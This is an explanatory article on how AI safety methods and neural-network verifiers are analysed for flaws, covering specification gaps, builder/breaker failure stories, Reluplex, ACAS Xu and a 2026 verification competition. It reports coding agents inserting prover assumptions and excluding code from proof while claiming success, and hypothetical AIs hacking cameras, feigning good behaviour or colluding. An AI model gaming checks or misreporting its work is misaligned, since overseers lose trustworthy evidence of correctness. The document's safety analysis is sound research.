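# How safety methods for AI are analysed for flaws once they are specified precisely

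## What a precisely specified safety method is, and why precision exposes flaws

An AI safety method is a procedure meant to keep an AI system from causing a stated kind of harm. Some methods act during training, for example by rewarding a model for answers that people approve of, while others monitor or restrict a finished system. Developers describe many of these methods only in words, but a few are specified exactly, as a formula, an algorithm or a theorem with listed assumptions.

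When a safety method is specified precisely, anyone can look for a situation that breaks one of its written assumptions, or for a harmful outcome that its written safety property permits. The claim at issue is that every method specified this precisely has flaws that such analysis can find.

### Specifications, models and guarantees

Much of the vocabulary comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. A specification is a precise statement of the property a system must have. To prove anything about the system, a researcher also needs a system model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The result is a guarantee, a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property".

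The computer scientist Jeannette Wing gives the usual notation in *Trustworthy AI* (2020): E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, the model M satisfies property P. For a self-driving car, M is the car, E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians, and P is a safety property. Writing E down makes the assumptions about the environment visible. For a machine-learned component, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data the component will encounter, including data not yet seen, and asks how anyone could come to trust D. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal to build AI systems around proofs that such properties hold, calls the description of the environment a "world model".

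A test checks the system on one input, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows, even when there are infinitely many. A failed attempt at proof can be just as useful, because it may turn up a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example in which a program returns its input unchanged, and the supposed property is that the output is at least 1 whenever the input lies within 0.1 of 1. Tests at 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would all pass, but the input 0.99 refutes the property because its output is below 1.

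The same approach works for neural networks because a neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through an activation function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a node that computes 2x + 1 and then applies a ReLU outputs max(0, 2x + 1). Large models consist mostly of a huge number of these steps.

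A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs, and today it is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to raise a numerical score called the reward. Nobody can directly measure everything people want, so the reward is usually a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model of a system meets a specification. It returns true, false or unknown. A sound verifier returns true only when the specified property holds, and a complete one returns true whenever it holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, explains that soundness prevents missed violations and completeness prevents false alarms. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since one that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

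### Four places where a guarantee can fail

Suppose a warehouse robot has a distance sensor with a range of ten metres. Let d be the distance to the nearest person as a fraction of that range, so that d = 0.1 means one metre. The policy is a one-node network that sets the robot's speed in metres per second:

f(d) = max(0, 3d − 0.3)

The specification is that the robot stands still whenever a person is within a metre, which means f(d) = 0 for every d from 0 to 0.1. This holds because if d is at most 0.1, then 3d − 0.3 is at most 0, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The theorem is correct, but a robot built on it could still hurt someone.

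f controls only the wheels, so a robot that has stopped driving can still swing its arm. The specification gap is the difference between the property someone wrote down and the safety people wanted.

The proof assumes that d is the true distance. If the sensor overestimates the distance by half a metre, a person standing 0.8 metres away registers at 1.3 metres, and the robot moves at nine centimetres a second. This is a model gap, a difference between the system model and the real world.

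The proof or the tool can be flawed. A verifier that checks only the two ends of the range, d = 0 and d = 0.1, would return true for this robot's small network, which happens to be correct. It would also return true for a larger network whose output is zero at both ends and two metres a second in between. The verifier is therefore unsound, but its result for the small network doesn't reveal the flaw.

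The proof uses exact numbers, but computers round them. In the standard 64-bit format, a program that evaluates f at 0.1 gets about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. This speed is far too small to matter, but the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the code. This part of the model gap is called the implementation gap.

All four have turned up in real software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German firm secunet in which AI coding agents wrote security software and a tool called GNATprove checked it. GNATprove proved 49,280 statements about the code, but defects remained. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof succeeded and the connection appeared to open, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent SSH program. The proofs missed the error because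 nobody had specified the correct order of the fields as a property.

The same project provides examples for the other three places. GNATprove could not model the source of random numbers, so it assumed that the component behaved as stated. When an agent could not prove some statements, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding sections of code from proof. The proofs also concerned the source code, but the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. Philipp lists such dependencies as the trust base, or trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean.

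Other proofs have used tricks like the agent's with assumptions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 44 proofs that had compiled in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Nineteen failed the audit because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. This kind of cheating is easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

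A wrong specification is harder to catch than an invalid proof, and it accounts for a growing share of the risk. Language models crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs in late 2025, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). A proof checker will reject their invalid proofs, but it can't detect that a theorem is the wrong one to prove. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs of plain-language requirements and formal statements to measure how often the two differ in meaning. Their tool has one model translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement.

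### Searching for failures before there is a proof

Most proposals for making advanced AI safe are far from being backed by a theorem, but researchers can still look for flaws in them. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, described one way of doing this in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking of a plausible algorithm for avoiding this and thinking of a plausible story about how the algorithm fails. One such story is enough to rule the algorithm out, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what is known about the world.

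Christiano's simplest example uses human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the series of actions with the highest predicted rating.

In the failure story, the predictive model becomes more accurate than the raters' own understanding of the world. Some plans gain influence in ways the raters cannot see, and some of these gain enough to hack the cameras. Hacked cameras can show a fictional future more attractive than any real one, so a search for highly rated plans selects a plan that hacks them. Christiano thought something like this was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. For his purposes, it only had to be possible.

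Christiano then adds detail to check whether the story is still plausible. For example, the plan might change some configuration files, opening a security hole, and send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Sometimes the added detail shows that the story can't happen. One of his stories was about imitative generalization, a scheme that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts well. In that story, the AI simulated physics at the level of atoms, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. A milder version, in which the AI reasons with concepts unfamiliar to people, was still plausible after he added detail, so the scheme had to be revised.

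Christiano writes that as an algorithm gets more concrete, it "becomes easier and easier to tell a failure story". This is partly because a vague idea covers a whole family of algorithms, and an objection has to work against all of them. A version that specifies its search procedure and its budget for human ratings has identifiable weak points. The remark is based on one researcher's experience, and the added detail may either reveal flaws that the whole family shares or introduce flaws that a better version would not have.

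Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. Even then, the best outcome he foresaw was a set of convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the strategy, rather than a literal proof of safety, and experiments could still bring surprises. He compared this to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of secrecy. He conceded that nobody can write out the world in full, the way a computer scientist can write out a troublesome graph.

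Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, recast the method as a game between a builder, who proposes algorithms, and a breaker, who looks for ways they might fail. Their example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI guards a diamond. People see the room only through a camera, and a complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the picture. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions about what the AI's predictor has worked out. One round goes like this:

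1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it is to train the reporter on easy situations, where people know the right answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. The predictor and the people each reason with a web of variables linked by probabilities, and the two webs differ.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce, one that translates the predictor's variables into human terms.
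4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, one that works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.
5. The builder may argue that the test case is implausible, and may demand more details of it.

If the people made no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on all the training data, so the data can't be used to pick out the honest one. When a plan fools the camera, the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and the builder has to try again. In later rounds, the builder adds human operators who try to trick other people, and then AI assistants that extend human understanding. Each addition deals with the previous counterexample but faces a new one.

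The players leave many details vague, provided they could be more precise if the other side asked. Christiano and colleagues treat difficulty in making a counterexample precise as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) adds that a game tends to start informally and grow more formal. If the breaker can find only fiddly technical objections, the plan's outline has held up.

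### Three readings of the claim

The claim that precise safety methods have discoverable flaws can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a precise method can be analysed. This is nearly true by definition, but it still matters in practice, because a reader who has never seen the warehouse robot can check its theorem in a minute and notice the arm in another minute.

A stronger, historical claim is that analysis has found flaws in the methods examined so far. This has to be checked case by case, and the evidence is probably biased, because a paper that breaks a method is easier to publish than one reporting that a method withstood attack. The flaws also vary in severity, and a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. *Ripple* (2026), a project on computing with chemical reactions, translated published proofs into Lean and found gaps in them, along with explicit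 counterexamples to some intermediate steps. The published theorem was still correct in each case, and the two gaps that *Ripple* describes in detail can be repaired.

On the strongest reading, every precisely specified method must have a flaw. No number of broken methods can establish this, and in a narrow sense it is false, because the theorem about f is correct and no exact number d violates it. The reading is more plausible if "flaw" means anything that allows harm. Dung and Mai (2025) hold roughly this view in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They think every safety technique has failure modes, conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing, even if it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The formal property may be too narrow, or the provably safe system may perform so poorly that nobody uses it. Their view is a judgement about technology in use. Some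 theorems do rule out certification, but each applies only to a particular class of systems and verifiers.

Vague methods are not safer just because they attract fewer specific objections. Any method in use runs as particular code on particular data, so a precise version exists even if nobody has written it down. A plan to have an AI "learn human values from feedback" doesn't specify who gives the feedback or what happens when they cannot judge the answer. That plan can produce the SmartVault's bad reporter as easily as a detailed one can, but the flaw takes longer to find.

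Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Independent checking also seems rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial study of its central claim. This is thin evidence, since one person coded only ten papers, but even the upper end of the confidence interval, 27.8%, would leave most claims without an independent check.

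### Objections to the search for flaws

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's post that the search discards good ideas too early. Suppose someone trains an AI by rewarding it for approaching a diamond. A breaker suggests that the AI might come to value the reward signal instead of the diamond, and the builder abandons simple reinforcement learning for something elaborate. Turner would rather find out which training settings produce the problem. He argued that repeatedly conditioning on speculative dangers leaves researchers in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

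Demski replied that the builder is free to answer with this kind of argument or to run the experiment. Probability can count too. A plan that fails only if ten coins all land tails may be too risky to accept, but if it would take billions of coins all landing tails, the objection can be ignored. Turner partly conceded, saying that he objected to the process as he remembered people practising it. The two still disagreed about how much experiments on present systems reveal about far more capable ones, with Demski doubting that they reveal much. Turner's warning seems right as a point about how to interpret counterexamples. A counterexample shows a gap in the argument for safety, but it takes further work to learn whether the method would fail in practice.

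A different objection is that many goals have no precise specification. Mike Dodds, of the formal-methods company Galois, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that compilers and cryptographic libraries are unusual in having clean specifications. Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF. PDF readers all try to repair malformed files, each in a slightly different way, and for most files in a large collection nobody can decide whether they are valid. The final specification neither matched existing readers nor settled how they should behave. When Dodds asks clients about an odd case, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

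Learned systems are harder to specify precisely. Albarghouthi observes that people use deep learning to recognise cats because they cannot define the task mathematically. Wing adds that some desired properties, such as transparency or ethical behaviour, may never have a formal definition.

Researchers usually respond by specifying less. Nobody can define a correct reading of every photograph, but a researcher can require that tiny changes to a photograph leave its label unchanged, or that an aircraft turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, instead states the property for the whole vehicle, because a specification for its vision component is extremely difficult or impossible to write. Dodds has some hope for partial specifications that developers already find useful, such as tests. However, a narrower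 property leaves more of what people care about unproven, and a property of the whole vehicle requires a model of the road, which moves the difficulty from the specification to the assumptions.

### Whether safety methods fail together

If every method has some weakness, the natural remedy is to use several at once. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, will all fail together one time in ten billion. But if they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the combined risk stays at one in ten.

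To see which case is closer to the truth, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions:

- developers unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- models that learn early to feign good behaviour
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code causes bad behaviour in many areas
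- tasks that are about as hard to check as to perform
- alignment training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's ratings supply the reward | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
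| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and the combined result trains a stronger one | 2 |

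The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice, the two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all their weaknesses. Of the three least vulnerable techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification would burden developers most. The third, representation engineering, is easy to apply, but a model that learns early to feign good behaviour might evade it. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

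The entries in the table are judgements reached by argument, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of the judgements are unstable. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to feigned good behaviour or collusion, but describe it in the text as possibly prone to both. Counting those two would raise its total from two to four and remove much of its apparent advantage.

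## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

A verifier can try to prove a bound on a neural network's output that holds for every input in some region. Most of this work concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the network's answer the same. Researchers began studying it after discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs the network gets wrong even though they differ so slightly from ordinary ones that a person may not notice.

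### The robustness problem

Suppose an image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. It correctly labels a photograph x* "stop sign". Let f(x) be the score for "stop sign" on an image x, minus the score for a rival label such as "speed limit". This difference is the margin, and the rival can't win while it is positive. The robustness problem is to show that

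f(x) ≥ 0 for every x within distance ε of x*

and then to do the same for every other rival.

Distance here usually means the largest change to any single number in the input (the L∞ norm). In an ordinary digital image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a distance of 1/255 of the full range lets every value move up or down by one step. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* warns that a proof may not reflect how robust the network really is if ε, the allowed distance, is too small. If ε is too large, the altered picture may show something else, and a new label would be reasonable.

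Testing can't prove a bound on a neural network's output because there are too many possible inputs to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and if each one can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images.

### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. If one knew which neurons were active, the output would be easy to bound, because the rest of a simple network only multiplies and adds.

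Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds together:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

We call these the sum neuron and the difference neuron. The task is to prove that y ≤ 3, or equivalently that the margin f = 3 − y is never negative.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 3, so a verifier that used only intervals would have to answer "unknown". The two neurons can't both output 2, because the sum neuron does so only if x2 is 1 and the difference neuron only if x2 is −1. Interval bound propagation misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate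 inputs.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. If the number z going into a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line joining its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

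y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, leaving an upper bound on y exactly equal to the one required, which proves the property. The true maximum of y is 2, but this calculation could not prove y ≤ 2.5.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two well-known methods, carry such lines through many layers. They also need lower bounds, for which they can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, because it stays below the ReLU. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods of this kind as sound but incomplete.

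### Splitting into cases

A verifier can find the exact maximum of a network's output by checking each combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Within each combination the network is linear, so its maximum is easy to find.

| Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
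| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

All four cases give y ≤ 2, which proves y ≤ 3 and also the stricter y ≤ 2.5.

Branch and bound saves work by splitting only where the straight-line bounds are too loose to prove the claim. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier first computes the straight-line bound, which is 3, so it splits on the sum neuron. If the sum neuron is inactive, only the difference neuron contributes, and its line gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This is at most 2, so the case needs no further splitting. If the sum neuron is active, the bound can still reach 3, so the verifier splits again on the difference neuron and gets a bound of 2 in both halves. It checks three final cases instead of four, and the saving can be much larger in a large network.

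General-purpose solvers can do the same job once someone has translated the network into a logical formula. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for numbers that satisfy a formula containing arithmetic. The formula describes the network and the allowed inputs, then adds the opposite of the desired property, in this case y > 3. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything in such a network except the activation functions translates into linear constraints, which are easy to handle. Each ReLU with input z and output a adds a choice: either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0.

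A mixed-integer solver expresses this choice with a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem much easier. For a single neuron, this gives the same upper line as linear relaxation. The solver then splits on the switches it has not yet settled.

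### Why the number of cases can explode

Each neuron that the bounds don't show to be always active or always inactive doubles the number of possible cases, so n such neurons give 2ⁿ cases. Sometimes all of these cases can occur. For example, if a network has n inputs between −1 and 1, and each of its n neurons computes the ReLU of a different input, then every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs for some choice of inputs. With 300 neurons, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

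That network is easy to verify because its neurons don't interact, so each can be bounded separately. There is strong reason to think that no method avoids the explosion in every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows in an appendix that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input produces a given kind of output, when linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the outputs.

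NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

The argument uses 3-SAT, an NP-complete puzzle about true-or-false variables. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turned each formula into a network. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. The clause above becomes

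1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

which equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

This works if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can be any real numbers in a range. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the values in between. For a tiny number t, they required

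max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t)

to lie between 0 and t, and stated that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass. But x = ½ passes too, because both terms are then 0. If every variable is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause counts as true, and the network reaches its target even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. The printed argument therefore fails. It is easy to repair, for example by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0, which between 0 and 1 happens only at the two ends.

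The proof that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the short proof of a "yes", but an input made of real numbers may have infinitely many digits. Listing which neurons are active works instead, because it leaves a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) pointed out flaws in the original proofs but saw no reason to doubt the result. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proofs of NP membership and hardness, and showed that the problem remains hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The theorem was correct despite its flawed proof, as with the chemistry proofs that *Ripple* translated into Lean.

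NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It doesn't rule out a verifier that is fast on the networks people actually build.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs were the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gave the advice with the lowest score.

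Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not show that the networks behaved well between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial solution and repeatedly corrects variables that are out of bounds. Reluplex uses separate variables for each neuron's input and output, and temporarily allows an output value that doesn't match the input. It corrects these mismatches as it goes, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each neuron. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the tighter bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

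General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Of the four SMT solvers tested, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none.

The main test was a set of ten properties. Some of the results were:

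| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
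| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not reported |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises either that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

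Reluplex also proved the three remaining properties, each for a single network, and one of the proofs took 50 hours. It made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 proofs of the threshold property, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. It used rounded arithmetic throughout, so its proofs carried a small risk of error.

The violation involving a weak left turn was a real defect. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, confirming a problem that had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They considered the 35 violations of the "never the worst option" property acceptable, because the written property was stricter than what people wanted. These violations came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away.

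The proofs also covered only the advice given in a single situation. None of them showed that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which is the system's main purpose. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on safe regions to prove that collisions would be avoided.

Reluplex could also check robustness. For one arbitrary input, it found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. Larger distances usually took longer to check. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a form of robustness that covers all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only for small networks.

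### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. An annual competition compares them on shared problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

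The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the properties, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

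The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. The competition checked four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This made 186 problems, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. Three tools solved all of them, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out. PyRAT finished each of the first 45 proofs in less than three seconds.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
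|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

As the table shows, a network's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers in the ViT benchmark were about two thousand times smaller and much harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had already made these transformers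 shallow and narrow and replaced one of their standard components.

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which problems people chose. Several benchmarks leave out problems that simple methods can solve, which makes the score lower than it would be on a random sample. But entrants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include, and they had little reason to propose networks that no tool could handle.

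Language models are far larger than any network in the competition. Dolcetti and colleagues note that these models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 300 billion would be about 2,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and about four million times the size of the larger ViT network. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, also lists large models and the lack of real-world validation among the field's unsolved problems.

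### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, because it was either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. A tool lost as many points for one wrong answer as it gained for fifteen correct ones.

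The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the output breaks the property, they penalise every tool that answered "holds". A near miss within a small tolerance for rounding still earns points, but the other tools aren't penalised for it.

This procedure is good at catching false reports of violations, but it catches a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and answers "holds" if none of the values it finds comes close enough to a violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 of them and penalised it only twice.

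This kind of error is even harder to detect with the ViT benchmark because its designers removed nearly all the images for which they could find an adversarial example. A tool called ACT returned "holds" for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. On another image benchmark, with simpler networks, ACT solved only 6 of the 180 problems. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers or may be unsound on them, and we can't tell which from its score.

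Two benchmarks test verifiers more directly. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. SAT ReLU consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Half of the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the correct answers are known. CORA, another entrant, made its only error on SAT ReLU. The organisers are considering using such known answers to judge future competitions. In the longer term, they want verifiers that answer "holds" to also produce a proof that a separate program can check.

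### What the proved properties leave out

Robustness properties cover very little of a network's input space, however good the verifier is. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has 100 test images for each of its two networks, and a proof about the region around one image does not cover the next image a camera takes. The regions can also be tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while looking at an object. The allowed movement can be, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, so a view of the same object from one step to the left is far outside the region the proof covers.

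Larger regions lower both a classifier's accuracy and the share of images for which robustness can be proved. For another benchmark, the researcher Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify. One of them, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under such changes for 66.0% of all test images. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

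For a self-driving car, a more useful property than robustness would be that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that shows a pedestrian. But nobody has a formula that identifies exactly those images, and such a formula could replace the network. Robustness avoids this problem by starting with one image that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give the same label to all very similar images. ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are physical quantities, so its properties can cover whole regions of the sky.

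The safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers for sentences that people send to chatbots, such as questions about whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest one containing the points for several variations of a sentence that keep its meaning. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662.

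Neither result applies directly to real sentences. A violation is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the variations the designers thought of, but another wording of the same question may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and does not check the much larger model that produced the numbers.

For a model that writes text, even the form of the property to prove is unclear. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that robustness could mean that similar requests get similar replies. But a model that gave the same dangerous medical advice however a patient worded the question would satisfy that property. Ruling out such a model would require a formula for "harmful", which nobody has.

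## Rounding errors in verified neural networks

The proofs in the previous section treat a network's inputs and weights as real numbers and assume that the network adds and multiplies them exactly. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The rounding errors were too small to matter for the warehouse robot, but a large network may round millions of times for a single input, and the errors can add up to more than the margin that a verifier has proved.

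By default, most machine-learning libraries use single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53, so it can store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly.

| Sum, worked from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
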